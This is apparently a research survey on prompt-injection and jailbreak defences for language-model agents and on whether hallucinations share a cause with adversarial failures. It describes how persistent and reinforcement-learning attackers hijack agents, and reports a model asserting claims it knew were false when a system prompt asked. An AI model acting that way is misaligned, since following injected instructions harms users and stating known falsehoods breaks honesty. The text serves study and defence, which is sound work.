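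The gap between clean and robust accuracy is wider on harder classification tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the top entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Attacks with the same perturbation budget overturn 43% of its correct answers.

### Why tests need adaptive attacks

A defence can make damaging inputs harder to find without removing them, and it will then look strong until someone searches differently.

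RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. Developers can build a defence that stops those attacks and little else, even unintentionally. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The network now in second place scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four networks with published robustness methods were left with a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less.

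Adaptive testing has broken many published defences, including some whose developers had already run adaptive tests of their own.

Research on language models also uses "adaptive" for an attacker who keeps rewriting an attack based on its results. "Persistent" would be clearer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two meanings, since an attacker can keep rewriting an attack without knowing anything about the defence.

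Meta-SecAlign, Meta's training method against prompt injection, shows how much persistence matters. The method uses a fixed template to insert an unrelated instruction into the text accompanying a request, then trains the model to prefer the answer to the original request over the answer to the inserted instruction.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On simple text tasks, the success rate of pre-written attacks fell from 98.1% to 1.8%. Two persistent attacks, allowed up to 800 attempts per task, still succeeded on 89.1% and 84.6% of tasks. A third used an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against the defended model, and succeeded on 95.1% of tasks within ten attempts.

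He et al. tested Meta-SecAlign on the same base model and found a highest attack success rate of only 12.5%. Their attacker was a small model with about 250 attempts to make the defended model misuse a tool on one of 40 multi-step tasks. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded on only 17.5% of those tasks. That model also finished only about 40% of such tasks without an attack, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. The 12.5% and 95.1% figures are for the same defence, but would seem to describe different ones if quoted without their threat models.

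### Training on stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues blamed Meta-SecAlign's weakness partly on its training attacks, which all follow one template. They replaced these with attacks from an automated search. For each training example, an attacker model proposed eight injections, the model being trained responded to them, and a judge model scored how far each response followed the injection. The attacker then revised the best one. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, they trained the model on the strongest attack found. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

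They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one while keeping the model close to a reference copy of itself. The reference copy here is the undefended model reading the injected text, which is exactly the situation in which it gets hijacked. The SecPO loss uses the undefended model reading the *clean* text instead:

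−log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | injected) / P₀(y⁺ | clean)] − β log [P(y⁻ | injected) / P₀(y⁻ | clean)] )

P is the model in training and P₀ is the undefended model. The preferred answer y⁺ does what the user asked, and y⁻ does what the attacker asked. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the reference model P₀ counts. The only difference from DPO is that "clean" replaces "injected" under P₀. This gives more weight to the examples in which the injection changed the undefended model's preference most.

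Chen and colleagues measured the two changes separately. None of the three test attacks appeared in training. A response counted as hijacked only if all nine judgments by three other models agreed that it was, and a hand check of 1,024 responses found no errors in this rule.

| Attack success rate | Template attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search, 800 attempts | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
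| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search, 800 attempts | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search, 800 attempts | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search, 800 attempts | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Stronger training attacks account for most of the improvement on Llama, but on the larger Qwen model the new loss contributes more against the two searches. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues reused the attacks they had found against Llama instead of running a new search for Qwen, and those attacks may have suited Qwen less well.

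The protection carried over to tasks where the model uses tools. On 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, an attacker with 800 attempts per task hijacked the undefended Qwen model on 65 tasks, the Meta-SecAlign version on 63 and the new version on 7. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks barely changed, from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen.

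This training is designed to keep scores stable, since it uses the undefended model's answer to the clean text as the preferred answer. Like a KL penalty, this preserves the model's old mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method does not specifically address the model's "existing errors, such as hallucinations".

### When a larger collection of attacks protects less

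In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether an automated attacker that succeeds more often supplies better training data.

They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. Both programs use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B at least once on 385 tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 187 tasks and collected 4,282.

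He and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection using reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when it finished the user's task and ignored the injection. They attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks absent from training, one fixed and two persistent, and recorded the highest attack success rate for each copy. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with attackers hijacking it on 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), against 11 (27.5%) for the other copy.

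The comparison was repeated with Llama-3.1-8B and with imitation training, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took on the same task without an injection.

| Worst result, tasks hijacked out of 40 | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
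| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks gave weaker protection in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. The Llama rows also provide little evidence about the effect of collection size, because the two Llama collections were nearly equal, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The main evidence that more attacks can protect less is therefore the eight-task gap in the top row, which could partly be luck. The results still show that a much larger collection doesn't necessarily protect better.

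The percentages also don't estimate how often attackers would succeed in general, because the test covered only known weak spots. Persistent attacks are resource-intensive to run, so He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition, which the Microsoft and OpenAI attackers also showed. An attack program can keep earning rewards by reusing the message that the user's job is already finished, changing only the details for each task. Both programs include a bonus for variety, but the bonus measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker earned it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist only one technique. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same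 prompt injection*, suggests asking vendors who advertise tests against thousands of successful attacks whether those attacks use different techniques.

PIPETTE, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, rewards the attacker for new techniques:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. The program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 recurring components, such that a few of them combined can approximate any one description.
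3. For each new attack, another language model judges how completely the known components explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. If the attack works, the attacker earns a bonus of one minus that score, so a familiar technique earns almost nothing extra.
5. Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the set of components. A technique that was new then stops counting as new.

The same score can be used to check the explanation. He and colleagues measured how well the techniques in each growing collection accounted for a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first two rounds, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit their explanation, but nobody has compared the judge model's scores with human judgments, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

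Training on the new collection gives better evidence. PIPETTE's attacker found 8,299 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others. The same reinforcement learning as before reduced the worst result to 8 hijacked tasks out of 40, and imitation training reduced it to 1. The largest collection therefore gave the best protection, so size was not the problem. The collections also differed in how the programs sampled tasks, so there is some doubt about how much of the gain came from variety.

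PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the model checks whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each tool call it plans serves something the user asked for. Because the injection's location is known during training, the training program can also give feedback on individual words. It computes how likely each word of the response would be with a note to ignore the injection, and how likely with a note to obey it. Words that are more likely with the first note than with the second get a higher reward.

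This feedback addresses a weakness of training that only scores the final outcome. A model that ignores the injection but abandons the user's task gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't distinguish the two mistakes. Standard training made models worse at ordinary tasks. The drop was large in one case, where Llama completed 39 of 97 clean AgentDojo tasks undefended but only 15 after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. The full PIPETTE method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 60 of the 97 tasks to 63. Three extra tasks are too few to establish an improvement, but they suggest that the protection didn't reduce performance on clean tasks.

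Fixed attacks succeeded on average in less than 0.5% of attempts against both small hardened models. Attackers who made about 250 attempts per task did better, hijacking the hardened Llama model on at most 1 of the 40 tasks, the hardened Qwen3.6-27B on 2 and the hardened GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 4. They hijacked the undefended GPT-OSS-20B on 37. He and colleagues did not report the same test for the full method on Qwen3-4B.

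These attackers were 4-billion-parameter models, and their prompts contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. The attackers were persistent but not adaptive in the stricter sense, so a stronger attacker who knew the defence might get through more often.

### What filters add

Commercial chatbots combine a trained model with filters that inspect inputs, outputs or tool calls, so a low attack success rate for the whole product doesn't show how much of the protection came from training.

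Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results with and without these outer safeguards. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards stopped a little over a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

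These figures also show why the number of attempts matters. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers' overall success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts. They needed up to 200, so some scenarios were probably much easier to attack than others. The figures without safeguards exclude the effect of the model's filters, but they still combine the effect of adversarial training with that of the rest of its training. Separating the two would require testing a copy of Opus 4.6 trained without the adversarial part, and Anthropic has not published results for one.

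Jailbreak resistance is just as hard to attribute. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If a jailbreak fails against Fable, the older model may have handled the query. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Running the same jailbreaks on both would show what those safeguards add.

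Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On its broader tests of attacks against agents, the model was about as vulnerable as its predecessors.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the attacker model GPT-Red, and they call it OpenAI's most robust model so far against prompt injection. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and in scenarios from a public injection contest it succeeded more often than human attackers had. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". Resistance to GPT-Red alone would be weak evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust, because the model trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

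He and colleagues compared defences more directly by adding each to the same undefended Qwen3-4B model. The figures below are averages over five fixed attacks.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Detector (PromptGuard) | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| Detector (PIGuard) | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
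| Separate planning model (CaMeL) | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| Training (PIPETTE) | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

The detectors do little harm when there is no attack, but when they detect an injection they discard the whole document, including the information the user needed. CaMeL plans the work from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted content, so it works less well when a later step depends on a document's contents. An adversarially trained model can ignore the injected sentence and still use the rest of the document.

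That is a real advantage for training, but PIPETTE's designers ran the comparison themselves and used only fixed attacks, the kind against which Meta-SecAlign had also looked nearly perfect. They did not test the filters against persistent attackers. Training and filters can also be combined, since a filter may stop an attack that the model would have followed.

Neither approach makes a model refuse to state falsehoods when the instruction comes from a trusted source. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to put the developer's and user's instructions above those in a document. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions, so a model can obey it, state something false and still pass an injection test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed system prompt instructions to assert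 claims it knew to be false.

### Attacks and budgets absent from training

For images, the protection applies to the budget used in training, and a small increase can defeat it. In the linear example above, the worst-case score after the adversarial training step was 0.044 at ε = 0.25, which still gives the right answer. At ε = 0.27, the attacker can lower the score to −0.013, which flips the answer. In a deep network, some images are further from the decision boundary than others, so robust accuracy usually falls gradually as the budget grows. It cannot rise, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does.

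For language models, the budget is often the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues trained against a search with 240 attempts, and most of the protection held when they tested with 800. On the AgentDojo tasks where the attacker eventually succeeded, the average cost of an attack rose from $5.92 against the undefended Qwen model to $34.90 against the hardened one. That increase would discourage an attacker with many possible victims, but probably not one with a single valuable target.

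Protection against unfamiliar attacks varies widely. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited training set, and the Microsoft defender trained by self-play stayed weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues got much better results. They trained the Qwen model only on short text tasks, but this also protected it during multi-step tool use and against instructions written into images. On DTaP, a set of 1,838 simulated attacks on agents, their training cut the attack success rate from 50.8% to 7.6%, compared with 45.9% for the Meta-SecAlign version.

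PIPETTE's results also carried over to new tasks, but these were closer to the training tasks. The training and test tasks share tools for email, calendars and banking, and some of the attackers' goals are similar.

Some of the DTaP attacks target factual accuracy. In one, the user wants a diagnosis for a simulated patient, and the attacker injects an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. The hardened model gave the correct diagnosis, while the Meta-SecAlign version gave a wrong one, as the attacker wanted. Across 481 cases where the injection was on the same subject as the user's task, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the undefended model and 12.3% against the hardened one. The false answers that adversarial training prevents here are ones that an attacker asked for.

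The attacks that still worked were less blunt. Chen and colleagues examined 140 attacks that succeeded on DTaP and found that the injected text often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 cases, the model also completed what the user had asked for, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

They expect some future attacks to contain no instruction at all. An attacker could file a false bug report, and the agent might decide on its own to install the package the attacker wants. Learning to ignore injected instructions would not protect against that.

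## The view that hallucinations and adversarial failures have one cause

Suppose an attacker rewords a question about the capital of Australia until a model answers "Sydney". The attack works because the answer depends partly on some feature of the wording that is unrelated to which city is the capital. Some users will include the same feature by accident. If the model then gives them the same wrong answer, their ordinary hallucination and the attack are the same failure, and training that removes the dependence should prevent both.

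A shared cause would explain how adversarial training could help people who never meet an attacker. The min-max objective rewards a model for answering correctly across a region of inputs, including some that ordinary users type. The view allows for hallucinations with other causes, but it requires ordinary errors to depend on irrelevant features often enough to matter, and attackers and users to run into largely the same features.

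### "LLM Lies"

Yao, Ning and colleagues made an early case for this view in *LLM Lies* (2023). Its subtitle calls hallucinations "features as adversarial examples", echoing a theory that attacks on image classifiers exploit non-robust features, which are real but fragile patterns in the data.

"LLM Lies: Hallucinations are not Bugs, but Features as Adversarial Examples" defines a hallucination as an output f(x) that lies outside T, the set of everything that is true. The input x can be anything, from a sensible question to a string of random tokens. By this definition, any attack that makes a model state a falsehood produces a hallucination. It is still an empirical question whether the hallucinations that users encounter arise in the same way.

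Their theorem concerns an attention block, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. The block multiplies each token's embedding eⱼ by a matrix W to get a "value", and its output at position i is a weighted average of these values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W eⱼ, where the weights Aᵢⱼ add up to 1

According to the theorem, an attacker who can perturb the embeddings can get any output from the block. In the proof, the attacker picks a target token t and adds δⱼ = eₜ − eⱼ to each embedding eⱼ. Every embedding then equals eₜ, so every value equals W eₜ, and their weighted average does too, whatever the weights are. To get the value for "Sydney", the attacker in effect replaces every word of the question with "Sydney".

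Yao and colleagues also tried this on a whole model, Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. By optimising the embeddings of a random prompt, they got it to output 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

Yao and colleagues then built an attack from real tokens. They collected common-sense questions that the model answered correctly, and made a false answer to each by changing the subject, predicate or object of the correct one. A gradient-guided search, much like greedy coordinate gradient, then replaced tokens in the prompt to make the false answer more likely. In the "weak semantic" version, the search started from the original question and could replace only a few tokens. In the other version, it started from random tokens.

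| Success rate | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a few tokens replaced | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Random tokens | 80.77% | 30.77% |

Longer random prompts succeeded more often. On LLaMA2, the success rate was 23.08% with 10 tokens, 30.77% with 20 and 65.38% with 30. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 26, so the test set probably had only 26 questions.

### What these results leave open

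The theorem puts no limit on the size of the perturbation. The perturbation in the proof replaces each token's embedding with another token's, so nothing of the original question remains. This change is far larger than the small budget that Xhonneux and colleagues used to train chatbots. The same construction works for true answers, since an attacker could fill the prompt with "Canberra". The theorem shows that some input can force a given output, and any useful language model needs something like this property because it must be able to write any word when the context requires it.

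The text attacks are more realistic, but they don't keep the meaning of the questions. Most of the altered prompts look garbled, and several contain part of the false answer. In the question about who founded Apple, for instance, the search inserted "Barry" and got the answer "Barry Diller". Yao and colleagues take such trigger tokens as support for their theorem, but a prompt that contains part of the wrong answer is more like a leading question than a harmless change in wording.

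The experiments also include no ordinary hallucinations to compare with the attacked answers, because every test question was one the model had answered correctly.

Yao and colleagues didn't test adversarial training either. They called it the most effective defence so far, but said it took too much computation for large language models. Methods that perturb embeddings, which take less computation, came later. Their own defence is a filter based on entropy, which is low when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. The system refuses to reply if the entropy of the first token exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 1.6, it answered all the unaltered questions and refused 61.5% of the weak semantic prompts and 46.1% of the random-token ones. More than half of the random-token attacks therefore got through, although they weren't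 designed to evade the filter. Because filtering doesn't change the model, the result can't show whether making a model less vulnerable to attack would also stop it hallucinating.

### Looking for a shared mechanism

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, extended the argument to jailbreaks. They describe a jailbreak as a search for an input that makes a harmful reply likely, and a hallucination as a shift of attention towards a chosen position in the input. They prove that the two corresponding losses approach the same limit when the model concentrates almost entirely on its target in both cases. This result requires a weighting term, λ, to shrink towards zero, whereas their second result, that the two losses push the input in similar directions, requires a large λ. The mathematics also represents factual error only loosely, since a correct answer can require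 a model to concentrate its attention on one position too.

Jin and colleagues tested two older vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Prompts designed to prevent jailbreaks raised the share of correct answers on two hallucination benchmarks by 10.6 to 15.2 percentage points, and remedies for hallucination cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 40.4 to 51.6 points. A shared cause would produce this pattern, but accuracy started so low (12.8–19.6%) that many kinds of instruction might have raised it, and they did not compare the defence prompts with a neutral instruction to look carefully. They also did not adversarially train either model.

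Evidence from inside language models points to a different shared cause. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons (the computing units of a network) whose activity predicts hallucination. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly in all ten tries and 1,000 that it got wrong in all ten. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using as few neurons as possible. Across six models, classifiers using fewer than one neuron in a thousand told true answers from false ones on trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

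Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Increasing the activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to give people what they ask for even when the result is untrue or unsafe.

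This is the best evidence here that factual errors and some adversarial failures have a common source. But the original argument is about dependence on irrelevant features, which is different from over-compliance. A model that always answers when asked will hallucinate even if its answers never change with the wording of the question.

A later re-test weakens the evidence somewhat. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two small Google models with three sets of questions. The neurons again predicted errors, very well on biomedical questions but barely on questions from web searches (0.974 and 0.628 for one model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). No neuron appeared in the results for all three sets, and 19 of the 22 neurons selected in that model closely tracked others that the search had not selected,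 so the search seems to pick somewhat arbitrary representatives of a larger group.

If these neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should make answers more accurate. In the re-test, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. But the grader counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop may come from questions the model stopped guessing at. That would fit Gao and colleagues' account, but Cavus and colleagues don't report refusals separately. They also didn't test whether the neurons affect jailbreaks or false premises.

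### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Natural rewordings test the view more fairly than garbled prompts because a user might type them. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) class the attacks in "LLM Lies" as gibberish and look for fluent questions that mean the same as the original. One language model proposes rewordings. The program keeps those that make a chosen wrong answer more likely, a second language model rejects any that change the meaning, and the search continues from the best of those left.

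The experiment used 347 multiple-choice questions for which every target model gave the correct answer the highest probability. An attack counted as successful if the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 tries. Rewording raised the success rate from 48% to 80% on Llama-3-3B, from 64% to 81% on Llama-3-8B and from 10% to 37% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

The starting failure rates matter as much as the increases, because Llama-3-3B failed on nearly half of the questions in their original wording, simply through random token selection. Rewording had less effect in a few subjects that mostly test recall, such as law and philosophy, than in those that test reasoning. Some rewordings probably changed the meaning, since two people who checked a sample disagreed with about 23% and 32% of the rewordings that the checking model had accepted.

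Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to questions about a supplied text. Their attacker can change the question but not the text. They removed chance by always taking the model's most probable token, so any difference in the answer must come from the question's wording. A judge model accepts a rewording only if each version of the question implies the other, and it also decides whether the answer is faithful to the text.

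They tested five open and five closed models on three sets of questions. For the closed models, they adapted the search by Liang and colleagues so that it used only the models' replies. The table gives the share of faithful answers before and after this attack.

| Model | FaithEval (deliberately false passages) | ANAH-v2 (general topics) | FailSafeQA (financial filings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% → 22% | 100% → 76% | 94% → 72% |
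| GPT-5-nano | 84% → 42% | 100% → 78% | 98% → 72% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% → 38% | 100% → 90% | 96% → 82% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 86% → 48% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 84% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% → 36% | 100% → 60% | 98% → 46% |

In one failure on a financial filing, GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries of a bank in reply to the original question but only three when the question was reworded. The one-cause view predicts this kind of error, since the model could evidently find all five.

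In other failures, the model abstains, which isn't hallucination in the usual sense. An automatic classifier labelled 22.7% of the failures from this attack as abstentions, including replies that the passage didn't contain the answer, and only 10.7% as containing unsupported or fabricated content. The corresponding attack on the open models searched for prompts that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely, and 56.4% of the failures were abstentions, in which the models failed to use information they had but stated nothing false.

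The largest drops are also the hardest to interpret, because FaithEval's passages are deliberately false and a faithful answer repeats the falsehood. One passage described a tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After an attack, MiniMax-M2.1 correctly called the disease a transmissible cancer, and the judge counted this as a hallucination. Gao and colleagues scored the same benchmark the opposite way, counting agreement with the false passage as the failure.

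The results on ANAH-v2 and FailSafeQA are more useful for judging whether hallucinations and adversarial failures share a cause. They show that a question's wording can affect an answer that should depend only on the question's meaning, even in fairly capable models. Sharma and colleagues found no clear trend with model size, and they left larger reasoning models and adversarial training to future work.

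Attack success rates measure how often a search finds at least one wording that makes the model fail, whereas a user normally tries only one. Suppose a model answers a question incorrectly for 2% of its natural wordings. An attacker who tries 150 independent wordings will find a failure about 95% of the time, but a user who tries one will see a failure 2% of the time. A model can therefore have a high attack success rate and a low rate of ordinary errors, and training that brought the attack success rate close to zero might barely change the ordinary error rate.

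### Errors that survive rewording

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word "confabulation" for ordinary errors that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with a model that is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, and they consider it unhelpful to call both kinds of error hallucinations.

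One way to detect confabulations is to ask a model the same question several times, group its answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" seven times out of ten and "Sydney" three times, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If it answers "Sydney" all ten times, the entropy is zero, the same as if it had answered correctly every time.

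Repeating a question, though, can miss inconsistencies that rewording it would reveal. A model may always answer "Sydney" to one version of a question and "Canberra" to another. *SAC3* (2023) describes a check that covers both kinds of variation, using a grid with a row for each rewording of a question and a column for each repeated answer. Such a grid can help sort errors by how well the one-cause view explains them.

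| Same question asked again | Question reworded | Can dependence on wording explain the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Canberra" | Sometimes "Sydney" | Yes |
| Always "Sydney" | Often "Canberra" | Yes |
| Sometimes "Canberra", sometimes "Sydney" | The same mixture | Not by itself; the model may be guessing |
| Always "Sydney" | Always "Sydney" | No |

The view is at its strongest when a model reliably gives the right answer to some wordings, because the model already has the fact.

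A model's answers to the same question can be inconsistent for more than one reason. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* cites a common explanation, that models answer even when a question goes beyond their knowledge. A model that is guessing will be sensitive to irrelevant details because nothing else determines its answer. Making it less sensitive would make its guesses more consistent but not more accurate, and could lead it to repeat one wrong answer instead of giving several.

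If a model outputs "Sydney" however it is asked for the capital of Australia, the answer is wrong but perfectly robust to rewording. Adversarial training therefore has no dependence on wording to remove.

Persistent errors make up a sizable share of models' mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. Across nine models, inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Dependence on irrelevant details may therefore explain a smaller share of errors as models improve. However, Tan and colleagues did not reword the questions, so some of the self-consistent errors might disappear under a different wording.

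These errors also seem to differ from attacks in how confident the model is. Yao and colleagues could catch many attacked prompts because the model was unusually uncertain about its first token. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, a detector based on token probabilities scored only 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models were about as confident in these errors as in their correct answers. The errors also don't seem to be mainly misconceptions that all models pick up from the same data, because only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B recurred consistently in Llama3.1-70B. But that comparison involves just one pair of models, and the second is five times larger, so it may have learned more facts.

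## The view that factual errors come from missing knowledge and rewarded guessing

A rival explanation of hallucination starts with the errors that persist however a question is worded. On this view, models state falsehoods mainly because they never learned the facts and because their training and tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

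### Falsehoods from pretraining

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of false ones picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a threshold of 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Their theorem links the two tasks:

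share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share of the test judged wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them.

A person's birthday has one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. True statements make up half of the test, so the judge gets half of the test wrong. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then implies that the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

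A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training text poorly and so have a large δ. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a mismatch raises the loss. A well-trained base model will therefore produce some falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from is true. Later training can change this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else.

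For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a model can only learn what its training data contains. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of missing facts with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact bound also subtracts a few corrections, including one for sample size of about 1.5 percentage points with 100 million training examples. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

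The capitals of countries appear in training data many times, so this bound gives no reason to expect a model to name Sydney as Australia's capital, and models rarely make such mistakes. The bound also doesn't explain every error about obscure facts. Book and article titles usually appear in several places, yet chatbots became known for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*, that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The 2025 version also lists false training text and questions unlike those in training as causes. The second leaves some room for the one-cause view.

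### Why guessing pays

Training after pretraining could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers often choose between versions of a model by benchmark scores. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses L points, then guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 × L points on average.

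| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing at 30% | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

The last column is L/(1 + L). The 2025 version gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. When errors carry no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

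Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that the model can adjust how often it guesses. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, recommends changing the main scoreboards, because adding a few tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

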